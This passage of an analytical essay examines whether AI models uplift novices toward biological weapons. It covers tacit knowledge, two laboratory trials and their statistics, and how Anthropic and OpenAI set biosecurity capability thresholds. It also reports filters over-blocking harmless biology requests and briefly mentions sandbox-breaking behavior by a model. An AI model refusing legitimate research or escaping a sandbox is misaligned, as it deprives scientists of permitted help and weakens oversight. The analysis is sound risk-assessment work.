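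They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, showed them one of several guides or none, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring, each from 0 to 10. Without a guide, the novices averaged 0.84 points below the expert teachers. The guide from the expert interviews reduced the gap to 0.43, and a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well, at 0.48. With the guide GPT-4o drew from the experts' replies, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to be meaningful.

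So the records of what experts did contained something useful that the experts left out when describing their own thinking, as Polanyi's remark would lead us to expect. The gain was fairly modest, though. The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the experts' own was clear only for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, which the experts' guide had mentioned only in a long list of options. This is weak tacit knowledge, which is fairly easy to express once somebody has noticed it. A model also did the scoring, and it may favour the style that a model recommends. Cho and colleagues tried to guard against this by using other models as scorers and by having experienced tutors rate 40 of the conversations.

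An online tutor works in text, so the transcript contains everything the tutor did. Records of most laboratory work are much less complete. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns scientists' notebooks into instructions for AI agents, treats notebooks as holding traces of tacit knowledge, for example in how an author qualifies a measurement or marks part of the data as unreliable. It does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded. Video would capture more, and a model trained on enough of it might find patterns that experts have never noticed in their own movements. The model would still have to convey those patterns to a learner or a machine.

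Machines may be the more likely way to overcome the barrier of manual skill. Chuma and colleagues summarise Collins as saying that somatic tacit knowledge becomes explicit when a machine reproduces it, whereas collective tacit knowledge will not become explicit in the foreseeable future. Olvera reports that well-funded laboratories already run automated systems, which experts must calibrate separately for each workflow. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. If they are right, manual skill could stop being a barrier without anybody putting it into words, and scores on written questions might not change.

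## Laboratory trials with novices

If beginners lack know-how that text can't convey, they should still fail in the laboratory when given better text. Olvera claims that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not from reading. Brent and McKelvey expect otherwise. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, they consider the Norwegian extremist's self-taught chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. A hands-on trial comes closest to settling the disagreement, because researchers give novices the instructions and record what they manage to do.

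### Eight weeks at the bench

In most earlier public studies, participants only wrote plans, and the few studies that included laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the much larger Active Site trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

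The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. The middle three formed the core sequence, a proxy test for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

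| Task | Successes with internet only (76 people) | Successes with models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring genetic material | 5 | 8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 |

The counts for single tasks were calculated from the ratios and differences in the paper. The last row shows the primary outcome, which the team had chosen in advance as the main result. The rate was 6.6% for people without models and 5.2% for people with them, a difference of one person.

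### Why nine successes say so little

The team had planned for many more successes. When calculating how many participants it needed, it assumed that about 14 people would finish the core tasks without models and 31 with them. Experts and superforecasters predicted about 9 without models and 21 with them. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the assumed difference, but that chance, called statistical power, falls sharply when few people succeed.

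With five successes in the internet group, the group using the models would have needed 13 for a statistically significant advantage. If the models had doubled people's chances of success, we would expect about ten successes, so the trial would probably have missed the improvement. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

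Suppose the models raise the chance of finishing from 6.6% to 9.2%, a relative increase of 40%. On average, seven of the 77 people would then finish, but four or fewer would finish in about 15% of such trials. If the models make no difference, four or fewer would finish in about 42% of trials. The observed result therefore only weakly favours no effect over a moderate one. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting that moderate effect would need about 1,800 people per group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

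The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The data do rule out the planning assumption that 40% of people with models could finish, because four successes would then be almost impossible.

### Evidence from the single tasks

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a test chosen in advance. They estimate that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. (This interval and the earlier one both end at 2.62, but they describe different quantities.)

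The estimate assumes that the tasks are related, so that success at growing cells is evidence about success at producing a virus. Because of this assumption, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though slightly fewer people finished it with language models than without. The pooled figure deserves less weight if the tasks are not alike.

The trial suggests that success at one task was linked to success at the others, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks doesn't justify concluding that models almost triple the chance of finishing. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success with the virus, about four people across both groups would have finished the core sequence, but nine did. The same people tended to succeed at everything, much as in the nested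 step model, where help with an easier stage adds few people who can finish.

The results for partial progress are more favorable to the models. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The 22 comparisons are not independent, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones. Some of the first steps required only starting the task or asking for materials.

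The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. But excluding dropouts can unbalance groups that random assignment had balanced, and this was one of several tests whose results were not corrected for the number of tests. In the full groups, the difference was just short of significant.

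### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, novices should have done worst where the work depends most on hands and eyes. Growing cells is such a task, because it requires sterile habits and the ability to see whether a culture is healthy. Yet 42 of the 76 people without a language model or a mentor managed it. Hong and colleagues say that this success rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the belief that the task requires a mentor. (The surprise can't have been complete, since their own planning had assumed 53% for this group, against the 55% they observed.)

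These novices could still acquire tacit knowledge by practising and watching videos. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show a movement that its maker could not describe, and viewers can then learn it by repetition. The result counts against the claim that nobody can learn such work without a teacher, but it fits Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge slows people down without stopping them.

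By contrast, people with language models did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with 16% succeeding compared with 18% of those without models. The team had assumed that 86% would succeed with models and 59% without them. A model ought to be useful for this task because it begins with a choice of materials and method that a person can make entirely on a computer. The model group asked for its first materials sooner but was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

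In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) explain much of this failure. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials. Since only 12 of them succeeded, manual skill seemed to be the problem. But many had requested several alternatives, only some of them right, so the SecureBio and RAND researchers checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested anything, 27 used a wrong combination and four used a wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

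If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed a bad plan may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis of this step covers only the model group, so it can't show whether the models misled people who would have chosen correctly without them. And 17 of those 29 still failed, so lack of skill seems to have been a barrier too.

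### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI provided the models and technical help. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had o1, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

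On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then found the intended product in samples from three people with the model and two without. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its table of individual results shows two, which agrees with the total.)

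If the model made no difference, an advantage as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With groups of five, even five successes against two would not have been statistically significant. The staff also helped people who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt, so the results partly reflect human assistance. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift and acknowledge that the study was too small to reach significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory had made a stronger claim five months earlier in a newsletter item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), writing that the findings show ways AI can uplift novices' skills.

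The staff's observations at the bench are more informative than the scores. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which the researchers had expected to suit beginners. Many found it distracting. It interrupted them with questions, they had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and they generally relied on text in the end. It also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers did not see this problem with o1 in the final study, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

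The imaginary red button was an error in the model's explicit information about a particular room, and had little to do with the user's manual skill. A beginner who had never seen the machine could not be sure whether the button was missing or they had misunderstood. An experienced worker would have ignored the advice. A written exam with a standard answer would probably not reveal this failure, because it arises only when someone tries to apply the answer to the equipment in front of them.

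The researchers conclude that studies should focus on how uplift happens rather than whether it happens. They recommend dividing a task into parts that every participant attempts, even those who failed an earlier part. Developers could then use the findings of large studies to build cheaper benchmarks. This is good advice for discovering the mechanisms of uplift, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to measure how often they operate.

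Their rule of thumb for sample size is less convincing. They suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a study should have about 100 people in the group with the model, to observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of succeeding, and even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have no successes in more than a third of such studies.

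The two trials had opposite problems with difficulty. At Los Alamos, so many people succeeded without AI that there was little room for improvement, and the researchers recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. A trial with such a task can need far fewer participants. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had finished the core tasks, five successes with models would have been enough for a significant result, instead of 13. But if a task is too hard for everyone in the control group, nearly everyone with the model may fail too, in which case the trial again can't distinguish a small effect from none.

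### How realistic were the trials?

Active Site's participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or hide what they were doing. They did each task separately and never had to combine the tasks into a project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the people who succeeded could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project by themselves.

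Other conditions made the work harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, or study the tasks at home. They had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and could start the last task only after more than half of the sessions had passed. A determined person could continue for much longer, though Righetti's estimates suggest that few people would. Hourly pay and a bonus on completion are also a poor substitute for an attacker's motives.

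The volunteers were also unusual in that the 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. Higher scores predicted success at growing cells, but earlier biology experience did not, at least within the narrow range of experience the trial allowed. A lower-scoring group might have had fewer successes in both arms, but nobody knows whether access to a model would have helped it more or less.

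Removing the safety filters was the right choice for measuring what the models could do, but members of the public using the same models would have encountered refusals, and the marginal risk from a release depends on those safeguards as well as on ability. The trial also tested ordinary conversation with a model, not software agents connected to laboratory tools. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. People who used the models more did not clearly do better. The model group became less confident that the models were useful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

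Laboratory uplift is also only one part of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but if other barriers remain, we would expect risk to increase less than laboratory success.

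The most important limitation is the age of the models. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the trial's last few weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. They also report that the older models did much worse with poorly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. Both findings are reasons to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they come from comparing advice, and nobody has yet shown that novices can turn the better advice into finished work.

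No published trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the Active Site trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark may help show whether models have become better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment, but it doesn't test novices doing the experiment themselves.

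### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think these trials study the wrong group. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial detects novice uplift, people with some training may have been benefiting for years. On this view, little uplift among undergraduates is poor grounds for reassurance, especially as people who have attempted biological attacks often had scientific training.

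Whether Aum Shinrikyo's staff count as novices depends on the definition. Critics point out that some of the group's members had graduate degrees in science, but Ouagrham-Gormley classed its staff as novices because they lacked practical expertise. Many of the participants in Active Site's trial were similarly studying biology but had hardly worked in a laboratory. The trial therefore provides some evidence about people with a general scientific education, but very little about specialists who lack one technique.

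One reply to the critics is that there are far more novices than experts, so even a small uplift could add many capable people. Experts also have less to gain if they can already do most of the work. Righetti's scenario for a future system assumes both, but the trial has not confirmed the scenario's large gains for people with less training.

Measuring expert uplift would give an earlier warning, while measuring novice uplift would show how far the ability had spread. Written trials suggest that experts do gain from using a model, but no published trial seems to compare their laboratory work with and without one. In the closest experiment, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real tests. The experiment showed that a model's suggestions can be useful in the laboratory, but it did not measure how much better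 an expert does with the model than without it.

Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher with three years of experience and one with twenty may need help with different things. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and to have half of them use the model first. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer participants. But the tasks have to be equally difficult, and experts who use the model first keep what they learned from it when they do the second task without it.

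## Capability thresholds built on uplift

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anybody knows how much it would help a novice or an expert in a laboratory. They use capability thresholds to make this decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post about the latest major version of its safety policy, calls the principle "if-then". If a model has certain abilities, such as helping people create dangerous weapons, then the company should apply stricter safeguards. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether a model has those abilities, which takes a long argument about uplift and barriers.

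### From an imagined attacker to a decision

The argument has roughly six steps, though companies often work on several at once. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a useful example because much about its testing is public.

1. Name an attacker. For Opus 4, this was somebody with a basic education in science or engineering.
2. List the barriers that this person would face, usually with a step model.
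3. Choose proxy tests for those barriers, such as questions about what went wrong in an experiment.
4. Set a score below which the model is too weak to add to the danger. The score of human experts is an obvious choice.
5. If the model scores higher, run an uplift trial. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 in written plans, just under the limit of 2.8 that it had set in advance for acceptable risk.
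6. Decide on safeguards.

When a model is weak, a developer can argue that it is safe from the question sets alone. An attempt fails if a single barrier holds, so the developer only has to find one necessary task that the attacker can't do alone and the model can't help with. OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning until 2025. In the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release.

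Even a low score can mislead if the testers did not bring out the model's full abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its record of policy changes that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. The original policy had also set a fixed sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would give a warning well before a scaled-up model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped this fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be.

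The choice of tests also affects which barriers a risk assessment considers. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it can build or adopt tests that reliably follow the potential for severe harm. This is sensible for a policy used to make decisions, but it favours barriers that a set of questions can represent. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because biological weapons could do more harm. That saves effort, but a model's biological and chemical abilities could differ.

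### Who is helped, compared with what, and to do what?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". The table compares OpenAI's framework with versions 3.0 (effective February 2026) and 3.4 (effective July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

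| Threshold | Who is helped | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain, and use, a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 in version 3.0 | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Not stated | Make or obtain, and use, a novel weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
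| Anthropic, CB-2 in version 3.4 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Develop and use a novel weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work through connected equipment | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with no human involved, produce a regulated or novel one |

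OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so help from any later chatbot counts toward its High threshold. Anthropic's policy names no baseline for CB-1, though its system cards use the tools of 2023. Help with a task that a novice could do with a 2023 chatbot but not with 2021 tools would therefore count as uplift for OpenAI but not for Anthropic. The thresholds also cover different stages, so a model that helped novices create a weapon but not use it could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching CB-1.

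Neither company says in numbers how much a model must help to cross its threshold. Anthropic uses the word "significantly" and OpenAI uses "meaningful", so two people could accept every result of a trial and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the line. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is unclear what ability the High threshold refers to. Righetti's hypothetical threshold, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who complete a set laboratory task, is far easier to apply. But a single number would tie the policy to one task, and a model might help a great deal with others.

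The thresholds have also changed over time. In October 2024, the lower threshold in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* covered models that could "meaningfully assist" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. By version 3.0, the weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons, and expert-backed teams had replaced state programmes. OpenAI narrowed its scope similarly. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, grouped all four kinds of weapon together and rated risks from low to critical. In 2025, the company kept only the High and Critical thresholds and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

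Version 3.0 also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. This resembles the argument for a moving baseline and has the same weakness, since every company can make the same argument about the others.

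### One missing specialist

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 again in version 3.3, in May 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace rare human experts, whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading universities, but none of the perhaps few hundred top specialists. According to ConductAtlas' record of the change, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes it as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

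The old and new wordings of Anthropic's threshold describe different sets of models. A model that significantly helped an expert team, but could not replace its missing specialist, could have met the old definition but would not meet the new one. The required harm, however, was lowered from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic may have been applying the threshold in the new sense all along, in which case the revision made the text match its practice.

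The new definition also implies that the binding barrier for a well-funded team is the lack of one specialist. Ouagrham-Gormley's history gives reasons to doubt this. The Soviet programme had leading virologists and plenty of money, but still struggled to combine different people's work. In her terms, a specialist brings personal knowledge, but a new team also lacks communal knowledge. Anthropic's definition does not ignore these problems, because it requires the team to complete the whole project with the model's help. But an exercise in which a model answers questions in place of a specialist tests only part of that definition.

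OpenAI's High threshold covers novices and known threats, and its Critical threshold covers experts and novel threats, so neither covers a trained biologist working alone on a known weapon. Anthropic's two current thresholds leave much the same gap. A model that helps novices would often help the biologist too, so the gap matters only if experts start to benefit first, as some critics expect.

### From "cannot help" to "cannot rule out"

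In early 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stronger protections. Three months later, it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls intended mainly to prevent theft of the model. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. The company's policy required them if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the lower standard, ASL-2.

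A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused by the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The confusion comes partly from a change in the term "ASL", which originally referred to both models and safeguards but since October 2024 has referred only to safeguards. A model can therefore operate under ASL-3 safeguards without having crossed the capability threshold that would require them.

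OpenAI did the same that summer. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold. In July 2025, it applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI called this a precaution and did not claim definitive evidence that the product could give a novice the help described in the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later applied the same approach to hacking capabilities.

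The new argument needs only a lack of the evidence of inability that the old one required. Suppose a project has six barriers and the developer has proxy tests for four of them. A weak model fails all four, and the developer concludes that it can't help. A later model passes all four. The other two barriers, perhaps manual skill and the ability to run a project in secret, might still stop nearly everybody, but the developer has no measurements to prove it. The developer can then truthfully say "We cannot rule it out", however strong or weak those two barriers are.

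A model can lose its clearance because it now passes every test the developer has, even though nothing has changed in the laboratory. The outcome depends on how the developer treats a barrier it hasn't tested. If it assumes the barrier is intact, it may miss a real danger. If it gives the barrier no weight, every capable model will eventually look dangerous. The policies are deliberately weighted toward the second error because the first could lead to far more deaths.

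Anthropic did try to examine one of the missing barriers in a 2024 pilot study, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The study found no sign of uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. That inference is reasonable for basic procedures but does not extend to difficult ones, which most of the novices in Active Site's later trial failed to complete.

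By 2026, Anthropic's language had become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy's two weapons thresholds, reports that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview to have "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because the model gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. This is odd evidence for a threshold about people with basic training. Information that saves an expert time will often help a novice too, but a novice may not recognise which part matters or be able to act on it.

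In the most recent decision, from November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, as thezvi reports. In its exercises with expert teams, no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It also found that the model relied on papers only superficially connected to the problem and overrated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Most participants, 13 of 16 in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Their answers suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but no control group tested this, and saving time on a plan that would not work is much less than replacing a specialist.

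### What does a passed test tell us?

Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is dangerous, even if failing it reliably rules out danger. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 would give novices dangerous help. All 10 pass a question set, and so do 45 of the 90 harmless ones. In this example, every model that fails is safe, but only 10 of the 55 that pass are dangerous, so passing raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 18%.

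As models improve generally, more of the harmless ones will pass. If 81 of the 90 do, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 11%. A developer therefore learns almost nothing from a saturated test, on which nearly every new model beats the experts. The developer still can't use it to rule out danger, so will make the same decision each time, and someone who sees a long series of passes might mistake it for growing evidence of uplift.

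Active Site's trial comes closest to testing this reasoning, because it used models from mid-2025, about when companies began to say they could not rule out uplift. Most novices failed even with the models' help, so models that passed the proxy tests had clearly not removed the barrier. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, so it would not have met the burden of proof Anthropic had set itself either.

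Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By version 3.0, it was promising to keep protections at least that strong. The provisional measure had become permanent, although the laboratory evidence remained inconclusive. Stronger models had arrived in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep the protections. But a developer may never test whether its original precaution was necessary, because the model in a trial is out of date by the time the trial is finished.

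CB-2 has the opposite problem, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what evidence would count as crossing it. Thezvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and worries that a series of modest improvements could make it hard to notice when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic used to choose its tests beforehand, but since October 2024 its policy has required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests might miss a new risk or set off an alarm too early.

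Both approaches have drawbacks. A number chosen in 2024 would probably be useless now, given how quickly models have saturated benchmarks. But a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can always find a reason why the latest model falls short. Anthropic compromised in its uplift trials by stating in advance what ratio or number of critical errors would concern it. It could do the same for each expert exercise and explain any change before the next one, even if the final decision remained a judgement.

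### The case for precaution

Safeguards can be worth having even if uplift is unlikely. Righetti puts the added harm from a hypothetical future system at about $100 billion a year. Suppose that safeguards would prevent all of that harm and would cost society $1 billion a year (an invented figure) in engineering and lost research. They would be worth having if there were more than a 1% chance that the model had the abilities in Righetti's scenario. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the chance would have to exceed 10%.

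The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily a company can correct them, since it can relax an overly strict filter but nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic adds that activating ASL-3 early gave it time to develop and test the protections before they were essential. It also argues that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies have weakened some of the material barriers. If so, a model that supplies knowledge could matter more now than it would have 20 years ago, because knowledge is more likely to be what people lack.

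This reasoning supports safeguards on the company's own products much better than it supports claims about how dangerous the products are. The $1 billion would also be harder to justify if an attacker could get the same help from another company's unprotected model, because blocking the answers would then prevent little harm.

### The case that it overstates the risk

Sceptics can reply that no capable model could meet this burden of proof. Ruling out even a moderate effect on tasks as hard as those in Active Site's trial would take a trial many times larger, so a company that waits for such proof will keep its restrictions indefinitely. Politicians and journalists may also read "cannot rule out" as "probably can". Most of the barriers that the argument leaves out are ones that historians found important, such as poor management, mistrust and the difficulty of combining different people's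 work. Leaving them out always raises the assessed risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological misuse of models is relatively low-stakes when people reach them through a company's servers. The company can at least monitor such use and cut somebody off, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model. The argument is about how much harm would follow, so it could be right even if the models do provide uplift.

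Biologists bear much of the burden of these safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, to stop its filters from catching harmless work, while still barring dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a later version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the two have equally robust safeguards. If that is true, blocking a large share of those requests had not improved safety.

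Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, still blocks most biology research tasks. An older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, so a scientist with a harmless question loses only the newer model's extra capability. This is a smaller loss than a refusal, but it affects the people whom a better model would help most.

These objections are stronger against treating a precaution as a finding than against the safeguards themselves, because a sceptic who puts the chance of serious uplift at 5% could still accept the calculation above. The dispute is then mostly about how much the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent. Companies publish far less about either than about their models' test scores.

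### Novices or experts?

The lower thresholds concern novices because novices are so numerous. Anthropic explained a change to its policy in May 2025 by writing that its threat models for this threshold involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It therefore did not require ASL-3 security to stop the few employees who might be able to steal the model, since they would add little to the total risk.

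Critics who think experts benefit first would reply that a few capable people can matter as much as many less capable ones. Righetti's estimates allow a rough comparison. The expected number of successes in each group is the number of people multiplied by the share who could succeed in a laboratory and the share who would try in a given year. The middle column shows a new scenario, in which AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates and helps nobody else.

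| Group | Successes per 1,000 years, baseline | Only people with doctorates helped | Righetti's full AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| People with science or engineering degrees | 6 | 6 | 132 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 17 | 26 | 190 |

These figures leave out everything after the laboratory, and all the inputs are uncertain, but they show why both sides have a case. At the baseline, people with doctorates account for just over half of the successes, so help for them alone would raise the total by about 50%, and a trial with novices would miss that increase. In the full scenario, about nine-tenths of the successes come from people without doctorates. If AI can help novices that much, they are the right people to test, but the laboratory trials have not yet shown that it can. Until they do, a policy that watches only novices could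 overlook a smaller increase that has already happened.

The companies recognise the danger from experts. OpenAI's post on biology mentions highly skilled people as well as those with minimal expertise, and the higher thresholds are about experts. But those thresholds apply only to novel weapons, so they don't measure whether a trained person has become more likely to succeed with a known one. A separate threshold would close this gap, but it would be harder to set. A useful research assistant is supposed to help trained biologists, so a company would have to distinguish dangerous help from the research help it means to provide.

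The safeguards make the same distinction between kinds of user. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions on biology than Fable. This makes sense if the main danger is an anonymous novice, who is unlikely to work in a verified laboratory, but it offers less protection against a trained person with a legitimate job. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish what the scientists intended, and scientists may be easier to notice because they ask more specific questions. But a company concerned only about novices would have had little reason to look for them.

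## Uplift and step models in cyber risk and AI research

A novice with perfect laboratory instructions still has to carry them out by hand. In computing, writing the instructions is most of the work, because a computer can run a program as soon as a language model has written it. If biological uplift is small because novices lack manual skill, uplift should be easier to find in computing.

### Where the attack chain came from

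Computer security already had its own step model. In 2011, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the "cyber kill chain", which divides an intrusion into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the intruder's goal. They took the name from American military doctrine, in which a kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it. An intrusion, like an attack in the biological step models, succeeds only if every phase does. The cyber kill chain appeared nine years before Sandberg and Nelson's biorisk chain, so it can't have been based on that model.

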